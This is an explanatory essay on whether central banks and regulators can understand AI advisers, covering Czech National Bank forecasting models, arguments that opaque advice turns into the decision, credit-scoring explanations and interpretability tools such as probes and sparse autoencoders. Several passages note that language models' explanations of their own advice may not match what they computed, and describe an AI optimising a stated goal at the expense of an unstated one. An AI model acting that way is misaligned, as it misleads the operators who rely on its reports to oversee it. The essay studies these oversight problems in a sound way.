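# Can people understand how an AI adviser represents a complex system such as an economy?

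## What is being asked, and why it matters when AI only advises

Central banks, financial regulators and other public authorities have begun to use artificial intelligence to forecast the systems they oversee and to draft advice about them, though the decisions formally stay with people. An AI used this way is an AI adviser, and its operators are the people who use it and answer for the decision, such as a central bank's staff or board. The adviser stores what it has learned about the economy as a very large collection of numbers, which nobody can read the way they would read a memo. The question is whether anyone can turn those numbers into something the operators understand, and what follows if nobody can.

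Suppose a central bank's board is meeting to set interest rates. The staff economists expect weak growth, but the AI adviser forecasts a contraction and recommends cutting rates now. The adviser has a good record, and the board has to decide whether to act. It can ask the economists for their reasons and argue with them, but the adviser gives it only a number, perhaps with a fluent paragraph of justification that may or may not describe how the adviser produced that number.

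### The Czech National Bank's forecasting model

The recommendation in that example is invented, but the forecasting tools exist. In 2023 the Czech National Bank began adding machine learning to its estimates of growth in the current quarter, which economists call nowcasts. The bank needs these estimates because official figures for gross domestic product (GDP) arrive late. The model uses dozens of indicators that are available sooner, including weekly data on electricity consumption and truck traffic.

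The bank's governor, Aleš Michl, presented the results in a lecture at Kyoto University, *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*. EconoTimes reported in *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) that the model's average error was 0.22 percentage points and the economists' was 0.21. Both sides had the same data and forecast on the same day, and the bank has run the comparison live since 2023 instead of relying only on historical data. The economists could use all the bank's models and their own judgement, while the AI was a single model with no human intervention. The two were very close on this task in those years, but the comparison covers at most about fifteen quarters, too few for a gap of 0.01 percentage points to show which is better.

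The model is a random forest, which averages the results of 1,000 simple forecasting models, each working from a random part of the data. In a random forest, the simple models are normally decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the inputs (did electricity use rise by more than one per cent? did truck traffic fall?) that end in a figure. Anyone can follow one tree, but it is much harder to follow a thousand and average their results.

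"The judge remains human," Michl said in the lecture, while predicting that the machine alone would soon beat the economists. EconoTimes' account of the lecture includes nothing about how the judge is to understand the forecast. The bank's researchers went further with a related model in *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, 2026), a working paper Michl co-authored. They forecast inflation with a variant of the random forest and added Shapley values to answer the common criticism that such tools are "black boxes". Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a result among those who contributed to it. In a forecast, an input's Shapley value is how much the figure moves when that input joins the others, averaged over every order in which the inputs could join. Domestic activity, foreign producer prices and the exchange rate accounted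 for a significant share of the forecast risk, as one would expect in a small economy that trades a lot.

The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* describes an early-2025 experiment with two language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Staff asked OpenAI o1 and Grok 2 to forecast Czech inflation a year ahead, as if they were making the forecast in each quarter from 2019 onwards. Over the whole period, o1 had a root mean square error (a measure that penalises large misses heavily) of 5.28, compared with 5.48 for the bank's core model and 6.63 for financial market analysts. This is weaker evidence than the live GDP test, because a model that has learned from text written after the inflation surge still has that knowledge when it is told to ignore later information. After a TikTok video misrepresented the experiment as a plan to forecast inflation with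 ChatGPT, Lead Stories' fact-check *Czech Central Bank Did NOT Announce It Would Use AI To Forecast* (2025) corrected the claim and also pointed to the experiment's methodological problems.

The bank's main reservation about the models was that "we do not know exactly how they arrive at their conclusions." For example, the staff wrote, nobody knew what the models assumed about interest rates or exchange rates. They judged that the current generation could support analysts but not replace the established methods.

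Other institutions are building similar tools. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, offers *BISTRO*, a general-purpose tool for forecasting economic data series. At the Bank of Japan, according to slides by Nakamura, AI agents draft market reports, with one agent for each market and another to coordinate them, and the bank's economists edit the drafts. Such figures reach the people who set policy. Before the random forest, the Czech bank had an index built from electricity use, motorway tolls and internet searches for unemployment benefits. In the Czech National Bank's *Forever Hawkish*, a lecture at MIT, Michl said the bank concluded from this index that demand stayed subdued throughout 2023. *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (2025), a review of the field, treats nowcasts as inputs to decisions and argues that high-stakes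 settings require interpretability and a sound measure of uncertainty as well as accuracy.

### How advice can turn into decision

Authorities that supervise banks and try to prevent financial crises might restrict AI to an advisory role as a precaution. Danielsson and Uthemann, economists at the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, discuss this precaution in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023). They argue that crucial advice may differ little from a decision, particularly if the AI's internal representation of the financial system is "not intelligible to its human operators".

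Their argument begins with an authority using AI where data are ample and the rules hardly change, as in fraud detection or routine risk management. The AI does well, people come to trust it, and it saves money, so the authority extends it to more critical problems for which it is less suited, up to policy advice in times of extreme stress, when historical data are scarce or even irrelevant. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to spread "by stealth" even in institutions that have ruled it out for high-level decisions, and warn that an authority that persists with traditional methods may be outmanoeuvred. Eventually the AI becomes irreplaceable, and although the board still votes, it has little basis for challenging the advice. They do not explain the mechanism at this point, but presumably the people who could have produced a rival forecast leave or lose the habit of making one.

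Intelligibility matters because overriding an AI adviser selectively only makes sense if the board can tell, at least somewhat better than chance, when the advice is bad. Suppose the adviser is wrong one time in ten and the board can't tell which time. If the board overrides at random, it rejects nine sound recommendations for every faulty one it stops. Unless a faulty recommendation does more than nine times as much harm as a sound one does good, the board would do better never to override, but then it would have handed over the decision, even if it kept the legal authority to decide. If the harm is that large, as it might be in a financial crisis, the board would do better to drop the adviser altogether.

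Danielsson and Uthemann's argument is conceptual, and they describe most of its steps as things that can or probably will happen. The Czech bank provides a partial check on this argument.

The best supported step is that a good record builds trust. Michl trusts the GDP model because it has a good record on a task that recurs every quarter and has a clear right answer.

There is also evidence that AI use is spreading, though not in the way the argument requires. According to the Czech National Bank's *AI & Data Science*, the bank bought a few dozen ChatGPT licences in 2024, gave every employee a chat assistant in mid-2025, opened its own internal chat platform in spring 2026 and set up an AI division that August. In 2025 it received 258 applications for licences to provide crypto-asset services, the most in the European Union, and used AI tools to help find gaps and inconsistencies in the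 paperwork. The bank's experts still decided each application. Use has grown quickly, but openly and largely in routine work, and nothing in this record suggests that AI is gradually and covertly gaining influence over interest rates.

The gradual loss of alternatives is conjecture, and so far the Czech case suggests otherwise. The economists there still produce their own forecast, and in early 2025 the bank was developing another model alongside its main one. But if one model with no staff matches a whole department, someone will eventually question whether the department is needed.

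The final step in the argument is that advice people cannot understand becomes, in effect, the decision. The Czech National Bank's *The macroeconomic forecast* explains that the bank's main forecasting tool has been a structural model since 2008. The equations in a structural model describe how people and firms behave. In an interview summarised by MNI, a financial news service, Michl said the board had defied the model's recommendations at the peak of the recent inflation surge because the model had underplayed the role of money, overlooked the economy's growing use of the euro and relied on false assumptions about how consumers behave when prices are rising. He also warned against "automation complacency", a term borrowed from the car industry.

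So a board can reject its model's advice. Each of Michl's objections names an assumption, which he could identify because anyone can inspect the model's equations. Nobody could have drawn up the same list for o1 or Grok 2, because the bank's own staff could not identify those models' assumptions about interest rates. The episode fits the claim that advice remains only advice when the operators can see the assumptions behind it. We don't know what the same board would have done with an equally mistaken forecast from an opaque model.

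The argument also has a gap, because a board might have good grounds for rejecting advice it cannot understand, such as a rival forecast that disagrees or a poor record in similar conditions. Intelligibility may therefore be only one of several ways to keep the decision in human hands. The people affected by the decision would find it harder to do without intelligibility. Danielsson and Uthemann ask how a regulated firm could challenge a decision that rests on an AI's output, and what a judge would make of the case if nobody in the room could understand the AI's reasons. Knowing that the AI's average error was 0.22 points would not help the judge much.

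### What is inside a trained model

Most of the AI systems in this debate, including language models, are neural networks. A neural network works only on numbers, so the first step is to convert words or sentences into arrays of numbers, as the BIS explains in *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024). The network then does a great deal of simple arithmetic. For example, one unit might take two inputs, a 2 per cent rise in electricity use and a 1 per cent fall in truck traffic. It multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.3, adds the results, subtracts 0.2, and replaces the answer with zero if it is negative. Here the answer is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) − 0.2 = 0.5. Many such units side by side form a layer, whose results are the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer produces the forecast or the next word.

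The fixed numbers in that sum (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) are parameters. A training procedure sets them by repeatedly comparing the network's outputs with the right answers and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The result of the sum, unlike the parameters, changes with every input. The list of numbers that one layer computes for one input is called an activation. The network's internal representation of the economy, which is everything it has encoded about the economy, is in the parameters and the activations they produce.

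"Black box" is therefore a slightly misleading name. The Czech bank's internal chat platform runs two language models on the bank's own server, each with roughly 120 billion parameters. The bank's staff could print out every parameter, but nothing in the printout would indicate what the numbers mean. Outsiders cannot even see the parameters of a model that a company runs on its own computers, such as o1.

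Sometimes the meaning lies in how the numbers relate to each other. To track prices, the Czech bank's staff took thousands of products from an online supermarket and used a network to turn each product's name into a list of 3,072 numbers. No single number stands for anything obvious, but the lists capture some similarities that people recognise. The list for a brand of butter is close to the list for olive oil and far from the list for an iPhone. When the staff assigned each product to the nearest category of the consumer basket, the result agreed with the shop's own sorting in 89.2 per cent of cases at the standard level of detail. It is much harder to tell whether the same holds for "inflation expectations" or "a bank run in the making".

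### What there is to explain, and what would count as understanding

People who ask for an explanation of an AI's advice may want any of three things, and an answer that provides one can easily seem to provide another.

People may want to know why an AI adviser produced a particular output, such as a forecast of 0.4 per cent growth this quarter rather than 0.8. Shapley values address that question. They may want to know what the adviser has encoded about the economy in general, which would affect all its outputs, including future ones. The Czech staff wanted this when they wondered what the language models assumed about exchange rates. Or they may want to understand the economy itself.

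An explanation of a model's output may not explain the economy. If truck traffic gets a large share of the credit for a growth forecast, that explains the forecast, but it doesn't show that adding truck traffic would increase growth. Traffic may be a symptom of growth rather than a cause, and a board needs to know which because it intends to intervene. A readable model can also be wrong about the economy. The Czech structural model's assumptions are in plain view, but according to Michl, several of them were wrong.

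Intelligibility needs a stricter test than whether the board found the explanation helpful. An adviser is intelligible if its operators understand it well enough to predict its output in a new case and to spot when that output is wrong. Prediction alone is not enough, because someone with an exact copy of the model could predict every output without catching any errors. Spotting errors takes some knowledge of the economy as well as of the model. The operators themselves must have this knowledge, since the specialist who built an adviser may understand it when the board does not.

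The test does not demand that anyone trace every calculation. In the inflation model of Blaha and colleagues, the forecast comes from comparing the present with the past. Each past observation gets a weight according to how often the trees sort it into the same group as today's data, and the estimated probability that monthly inflation will be at or below some rate *q* is

$$\hat F(q) = \sum_i w_i \, \mathbf{1}[\pi_i \le q],$$

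which is just the total weight of the past observations in which inflation, π, was at or below *q*. It follows that the model cannot give any probability to a monthly inflation rate higher than the highest in its training data. The final forecast is a weighted average of points on this distribution, so it cannot go higher either. An operator who knows this can predict one sort of failure in advance without following a single tree. That is a modest piece of understanding, but it is the right sort, and it would matter most in a price surge without precedent.

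Opinions differ on whether operators can understand an AI adviser well enough when it covers a whole economy. Some hold that explanation works for narrow, repeated decisions but fails for problems such as preventing a financial crisis, where events are rare and participants react to whatever the authority does. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks are more hopeful. They think they can decode a network's internal representation into concepts people recognise, even though nobody designed it to be read. Others would rather give operators models that people can follow from the start, perhaps with AI agents to run them. Still others would test the adviser instead of asking for explanations, and trust it only as far as its behaviour in the tests warrants.

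## The case that explanation stops at whole-system problems

Economists who study financial crises have made the most developed argument that explanation fails for whole economies and financial systems. In *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk*, Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2017) start with micro-level problems, which are narrow decisions that recur often under stable rules, such as a loan application or a fraud alert. An authority can judge an AI on these problems by its results, so "it does not matter how the engine came to its answer". Macro-level problems concern the whole system, and the main example is preventing a financial crisis. Results on these problems come too rarely to show whether the AI is reliable, and one failure can be catastrophic, so the AI would have to explain its reasoning before anyone could sensibly trust it.

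They doubted that it could, because much of AI's usefulness, they wrote, comes from finding representations of data that are "inherently non-transparent to the human mind". If that is right, operators who have no track record to rely on can't get an explanation instead. In 2017 they expected policymakers to reject advice that came without reasons. A few years later, Danielsson and Uthemann thought the authorities might have no choice but to accept such advice.

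### Six criteria and two decisions

Danielsson and Uthemann propose six criteria for judging whether a task suits AI. Deciding on a loan and resolving a banking crisis fall at opposite ends of all six.

| Criterion | Loan decision | Resolving a banking crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Data: are there enough cases to learn from? | Many thousands of past loans | Very few crises, each different |
| Changing rules: do the rules hold still? | Yes, for the time a decision takes | No, governments may rewrite them overnight |
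| Objectives: can anyone state the goal? | Lend to people who will repay, within the law | Several goals, which conflict and shift |
| Authority: who may decide? | One official or one system | Central bank, supervisors and ministers, often in several countries |
| Responsibility: who answers for mistakes? | The lender | Often unclear, sometimes even afterwards |
| Consequences: what does a mistake cost? | One bad loan or one wrongful refusal | Up to trillions of dollars |

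Their ratings cover the work of regulators, which doesn't include lending. The rated tasks closest to lending are consumer protection and day-to-day risk management, where they rate the data as ample, the rules as stable and the consequences of mistakes as small or moderate.

The rules change in a crisis because governments often set the law aside to end one, as Switzerland did in 2023 to push through the takeover of Credit Suisse. Objectives are an even harder problem than rules. Danielsson and colleagues imagine an operator who tells an AI to minimise a quantity *f* when the real aim is to minimise *f* + *z*, where *z* is something the operator has overlooked or can't spell out. The AI may then reduce *f* by making *z* much worse. People make this mistake too. During the Great Depression, the Federal Reserve worried about inflation and about encouraging reckless behaviour, and neglected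 deflation and failing banks. But people can notice *z* along the way and change their goal. A lender's AI also has a *z*, such as the requirement not to discriminate, but the lender has thousands of cases in which to discover the omission.

### Rare events, each different in detail

A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. If the risk were the same every year and independent of other years, thirty years of detailed records from one country would have about an even chance of containing no crisis. Pooling records across countries helps, because the OECD's 38 members together average nearly one national crisis a year. However, crises come in clusters, as in 2008, so the pooled count overstates the number of independent examples.

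Danielsson and Uthemann trace all crises to heavy borrowing, a rush for safety under stress, and opacity that makes institutions distrust one another. These causes are too general to show a supervisor where to look. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2019) illustrates this with American subprime mortgages, the home loans to borrowers with poor credit that were behind the 2008 crisis. The whole market was worth less than $1 trillion. If half the borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered half the money, the losses would have been under $250 billion. But the stock market crash of 1987 destroyed more than $3 trillion worldwide, in late-2010s dollars, and had little effect on the real economy.

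The mortgages did so much more damage because banks had packaged them into complex securities, often with a promise to supply cash if buyers disappeared. The firms in this chain answered to different regulators in American states, New York and London. All the information existed somewhere, but nobody put it together. In 2019 the three economists wrote that AI could not have done so either. They had been slightly less certain in 2017, when they thought an AI told to look for generic danger signs might have managed each step separately, though probably not the whole chain. Neither judgement rests on an experiment, and both came before today's language models, which can read the contracts as well as the prices.

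### Participants who react

Even plentiful data can mislead if people change their behaviour in response to policy. The standard example is the Phillips curve. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found, in nearly a century of British data, that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Governments came to treat this as a menu, from which they could choose less unemployment at the price of more inflation. A simple modern version, with made-up numbers, is

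$$\pi = \pi^e - 0.5\,(u - 5),$$

where π is inflation, *u* is unemployment and π^e is the inflation that people expect, all in per cent. Suppose people have expected 2 per cent for decades. The data will then show 2 per cent inflation when unemployment is 5 per cent and 3 per cent inflation when unemployment is 3 per cent. A model trained on these data would imply that cutting unemployment by two points costs one point of inflation. But if the government holds unemployment at 3 per cent, people start to expect 3 per cent inflation and bargain for wages to match. Inflation goes to 4 per cent, then 5. The pattern in the data was real, but it depended on expectations that the policy itself changed. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together in many countries.

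The economist Robert Lucas generalised the point in 1976, arguing that how people make decisions depends on the policy they live under, so relationships estimated under an old policy are a poor guide to a new one. Economists now call this the Lucas critique. Charles Goodhart had made a related observation in 1974, now known as Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once an authority tries to use it for control. For instance, if a regulator caps one measure of bank risk, banks will look for risks that the measure misses.

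Many economists responded to Lucas by building structural models, like the Czech National Bank's, whose equations describe behaviour directly. Danielsson (2025), in the slides *AI and financial stability*, argues that neural networks share the weakness of the older models because they are reduced-form, meaning that they capture how variables have moved together but not why. To learn how people react, they would need policy experiments in their training data. A lender can run such an experiment by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse, but a central bank can't start a bank run to see what happens.

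The financial system can also produce its own shocks. Danielsson and colleagues distinguish exogenous risk, which comes from outside the system as an asteroid would, from endogenous risk, which participants create by reacting to one another. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of bonds, $90 million of it bought with borrowed money, and its lenders let it hold at most ten times its own capital. If bond prices fall by 2 per cent, the bonds are worth $98 million and the fund's capital shrinks from $10 million to $8 million. It may now hold only $80 million of bonds, so it must sell $18 million worth. One fund's sale has little further effect, but if many funds have the same limit, their sales push prices down again and force more selling. If a model is trained on calm years, its data will include many 2 per cent falls, nearly all of them harmless.

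Danielsson calls the combined result "wrong way risk", a finance term for the risk that a debtor owes you the most just when they are least able to pay. Applied to AI, it means that "when AI is needed the most, it knows the least". Operators want the best explanations for the most serious decisions, which concern the situations the AI has had the least opportunity to learn about.

### How well explanation works for a loan

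Credit scoring is a good example of what explanation can do in favourable conditions, because the law has long required it and researchers have tested the methods.

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which includes official comments on the rule, the lender must name the main factors it actually scored, even one whose relevance the applicant may not see, such as the age of a car. Saying only that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score isn't enough. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The comments also advise that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

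The bureau addressed AI directly in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample checklist if those weren't their real reasons. It withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to the Federal Register (2025). The withdrawal did not include the regulation, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors scored.

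European law requires more. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that she was entitled to understand which of her personal data had gone into the score and how. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

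Lenders have two main ways of producing such reasons, and Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *Explaining Explainability*. SHAP, a widely used way of calculating Shapley values, takes the gap between an applicant's score and the average score and assigns part of it to each input. Alice scores 720 against an average of 650. Her income adds 30 points, her clean payment record 25, her low debts relative to income 20 and her long credit history 10. A newly opened account subtracts 10 points and heavy use of her credit limit subtracts 5. The other method, a counterfactual explanation, gives a change that would have altered the result. Bob scores 640, too low for a loan. He would score above 700 if he earned 60,000 instead of 40,000, or if he used 30 per cent of his available credit instead of 85 per cent.

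Both methods have problems even here. To work out what an input contributes, SHAP replaces it, usually with values from other people's records, and the result depends on which records it uses. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran it repeatedly on the same models with different samples of 100 records. In one example from a German credit dataset, the first run gave the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three reasons for a refusal. A second run instead gave savings, the checking account and credit history, although the model was highly confident and its prediction had not changed. A more refined sampling method left the rankings about as unstable. Summarising the records into clusters gave more stable results, but these could differ greatly from results based on the full data.

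The method in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts an applicant's data into six blocks, so that 2⁶ = 64 runs of the model give an exact answer for each comparison applicant. This removes the sampling noise, but someone still has to choose the comparison applicants. And if the answer is the block for revolving credit, the applicant doesn't learn whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

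The CFPB's comments allow at least two comparisons, one with applicants who barely passed and one with all applicants, and the two can give different answers. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for payment history and 12 for income. Applicants who barely passed averaged 20 and 18, so payment history is the bigger shortfall in the first comparison. All applicants averaged 22 and 28, so income is the bigger shortfall in the second.

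Counterfactuals give the explainer even more choice, because many different changes would have got Bob his loan. Bauer and colleagues point out that a bank could mention the ones that put the responsibility on him, such as earning more, and leave out any that would expose illegal discrimination.

Researchers have devised tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but these can also conflict. One test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the output changes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. For example, a model might give a 90 per cent probability that someone with late payments, high debts and a good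 income should be refused. With only the late payments as input, the probability would stay at 90 per cent, and with only the debts it would fall to 85 per cent, so the first test favours late payments as the explanation. Removing the late payments would lower the probability to 80 per cent, and removing the debts would lower it to 60 per cent, so the second test favours the debts. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that whoever picks a test has to justify it by what the explanation is for.

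So explanation works less well at the micro level than the contrast with the macro level suggests. A US lender has to supply a short list of true factors, which would hardly help anyone predict the next applicant's score. The real safeguard is that the lender makes many loans and can check the model's forecasts against the results. If the model gives each borrower in a group a 5 per cent chance of default, the lender can wait and see whether about 5 per cent of them default. That supports the 2017 argument that a record of results takes the place of an explanation at the micro level.

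### A model can be wrong and still be readable

Scarce data and reactive participants are good reasons to expect that an AI adviser's internal representation of the financial system will be wrong in a crisis, but they don't show that people can't understand it. The Phillips curve fits on one line, yet it misled governments that could read it. Conversely, a network can score loans accurately for years without anyone understanding how. The six criteria concern how well the AI can learn the task, who decides, and who bears the consequences if it fails, not whether operators can understand it.

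The economists have a separate reason to expect unreadable representations, the nature of the networks themselves. Danielsson and Uthemann describe an AI's yes or no as the product of "one particular configuration of a trillion parameters". But a fraud detector built on the same network would be just as hard to read, so this reason isn't specific to whole-system problems. A model's size also doesn't have to match the size of its subject. The Czech National Bank's forecast for the whole economy comes from 1,000 simple models, and a lender could easily use something far larger to screen loans. The claim about unreadability is also a judgement rather than the result of trying to decode a network. Danielsson's 2025 slides describe explainability in the leading models as limited but improving, though they also advise authorities to stop demanding it.

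Repetition makes it easier to check both whether an explanation matches the model and whether the model matches the world. Anyone with access to Bob's scoring model can make the first check by setting his credit use to 30 per cent and seeing whether the score passes 700, without any loan outcomes. A central bank could do the same with its adviser by changing an input, such as the interest rate, and seeing whether the forecast moves as the explanation implies. Checking the model against the world requires outcomes, and crises provide very few.

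Even the first check is harder for a whole economy. Someone can change Bob's credit use and leave most of his file alone. But the failure of a large bank would move interest rates, exchange rates and lending together, so an operator who changed only one input would be testing the adviser on an economy that could not exist. Credit data have a milder version of this problem. For example, the method with six blocks doesn't check whether its mixtures of two applicants are plausible.

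A track record depends on whether a decision recurs often enough, in similar enough conditions, for results to accumulate, rather than on the size of the subject. Danielsson and Uthemann group routine forecasting with day-to-day risk management because both have ample data and mostly clear objectives, and a quarterly GDP forecast is about an entire economy. The frequency of crises doesn't settle whether an economy has a short explanation at all.

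Human experts face the same obstacles, as Danielsson and Uthemann concede, and supervisors in 2007 missed the danger too. In 2017 Danielsson and colleagues thought people had one clear advantage, because a committee could question its experts but had "no obvious way of entering into a dialogue" with an AI. Language models can now answer a committee's questions, but their answers may not describe what the model computed. Danielsson's slides call explanations of this kind partial, and often incorrect and misleading.

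The surviving part of the argument is that operators can't spot errors without some idea of what a right answer looks like. A loan officer knows that missed payments are a sensible reason to refuse credit and that the applicant's shoe size isn't. Financial authorities generally learn which data mattered only after a crisis. Suppose an adviser had forecast a collapse in early 2007, and a perfectly faithful explanation had traced the forecast to promises of cash attached to mortgage securities. The board could have understood the explanation fully and still dismissed it as a quirk of the model, since hardly anyone then thought those promises endangered the whole system.

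On the other hand, being able to read even a poor representation would be useful, because operators could see what it lacks. If they saw that an adviser had encoded nothing about how banks behave when they lose funding, they would know to discount its advice in a panic, just as anyone who understands the Czech inflation model knows that it can't forecast a record. If Danielsson is right that AI has learned least about crises, operators have more reason to examine the adviser before one happens.

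## The case that a network's internal representation can be decoded

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, think people may be able to decode an AI adviser's internal representation. They argue that if a network forecasts contractions and recoveries better than chance, its activations must differ between the two in a way that tracks the economy, because the network computes its forecasts from those activations. Researchers can also record every activation, rerun the network as often as they like and change any number in it, none of which is possible with a human expert.

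But this shows only that the network contains the information. It could be in a form that no person would recognise, like the text of an encrypted book. Two hypotheses give reasons to expect a more readable form.

### Why a network might have human concepts

The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposes that most systems affect distant things only through a few summary quantities, and that many kinds of learner will end up using the same summaries. For example, you can predict how a gas will push a piston from its temperature, pressure and volume, without knowing the position of every molecule. People use these concepts because they work, so a network trained to predict gases should learn them too. Wentworth adds in a set of slides that science could hardly work as it does unless something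 like this were often true.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved part of the idea in *Natural Latents*. They show when two agents that make the same predictions, but explain them with different hidden quantities, are sure to be able to translate one agent's quantities into the other's. Roughly, a quantity translates if it accounts for everything the parts of the system have in common and can be worked out from any one part. Inflation comes close to meeting both conditions. You could estimate it from either half of the goods in the shops, and once you know it, price rises in one half tell you little more about the other. The danger in the subprime mortgage chain failed the second condition, because no single link revealed it. The theorem also assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, but a board most needs a translation when it disagrees with its adviser.

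A reader commenting on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that science shows useful abstractions exist, but not that each phenomenon has only one good set of them. The existence of competing scientific schools, of which economics has many, suggests otherwise. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's programme, formally proves several results but criticises the programme's progress and methods. The hypothesis is plausible for quantities like inflation but much less secure for those a crisis depends on.

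The other hypothesis, which has more data behind it, is that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) and give three reasons: fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a single task, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

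Huh and colleagues tested this by giving pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then checking whether pictures with similar activations had captions with similar activations. The score is the average share of an item's nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. This is well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance with ten neighbours and 1,024 items, but far from complete agreement. The researchers leave open whether the gap is noise or a sign of major differences. They also reproduced an earlier finding that language models place colours at roughly the distances people perceive between them, which is more direct evidence of a human-like representation.

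Later work narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores rise with a network's size even when two networks have nothing in common. To correct for this, they measured how much similarity remained after shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. The correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and a standard measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the items by the shortest possible connections and found that models increasingly agreed on these links too, but much less on the distances. For example, two models might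 both link 2008 with 1929 but disagree on how alike the two years were.

All this evidence comes from images, video and text. Huh and colleagues warn that special-purpose systems might not converge, because shortcuts may work better for them. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for models of how a system changes when someone acts on it, the kind a central bank needs. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers don't yet agree on what the representations are converging to. Even if networks do converge, their shared representation could differ from people's. The two hypotheses make it reasonable to look for familiar concepts in an adviser, but they don't show that the concepts are there.

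### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Suppose a central bank's staff want to know whether their adviser has encoded how short of funding the banks are. They run the adviser on several hundred past months for which they have a measured index of funding stress, *y*, and record the activation *h* at one layer each time. They then choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

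$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b$$

comes as close as possible to the index. If the activation for one month is (2, 0.1, 3), the weights are (0.5, 0, 1) and the constant is 1, the probe reads 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 3 + 1 = 5. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and with thousands of weights and a few hundred months a probe can fit the past perfectly by luck. So the staff have to judge it on months they left out of the fitting.

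A good probe shows that a layer contains a known quantity in a simple form. It doesn't show that the adviser uses the quantity, because probes can pick up correlations that the rest of the network doesn't use (Munigety 2026, *From Correlation to Cause*). An operator without technical training could read the adviser's internal estimate of funding stress, for example, on a dial next to its forecast. If the dial showed low stress during an obvious squeeze, the board would have a reason to distrust the forecast. But somebody must first name and measure the quantity, and there are few labelled examples from the early stages of a crisis.

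Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. A single number in an activation often plays a part in several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of these directions, called features, and describes each activation with only a few of them. In one common version,

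$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first formula gives every feature a coefficient and sets all but the *k* largest to zero. The second multiplies each remaining feature by its coefficient and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the constants *b* to reduce the squared error ‖*h* − ĥ‖² across many activations.

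Suppose the activation is again (2, 0.1, 3) and the dictionary has four features: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). With the constants set to zero, each coefficient is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the activation and the feature, which gives 2, 0.1, 3 and 1.28. If *k* is 2, only the 3 and the 2 are kept, so the rebuilt activation is (2, 0, 3), with a squared error of 0.01. Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the inputs that give it the highest coefficients. If the coefficient of (0, 0, 1) is highest in the autumn of 2008 and in March 2020, a reasonable label is "banks short of funding".

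An operator could read a list of labelled features, such as "banks short of funding: 3; weak exports: 2". But specialists have to produce the list, and each label is only a guess based on examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of a newer method, Anthropic says that trained researchers have to carefully interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and similar tools.

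### Changing a feature to see what happens

Researchers can find out whether a network uses a feature by changing it. In the example, they could change the coefficient for "banks short of funding" from 3 to 0, which turns the activation into (2, 0.1, 0), then run the remaining layers. If the growth forecast rises from −0.5 to 0.3 per cent, the feature was helping to lower it. If the forecast doesn't change, either the feature doesn't matter or the network has the same information elsewhere.

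Munigety studied GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". They copied activations from one run of the model into another run with different names. Copying the output of only one of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information between words, restored the original answer's full advantage. So researchers can sometimes trace a narrow task to a specific part of a model.

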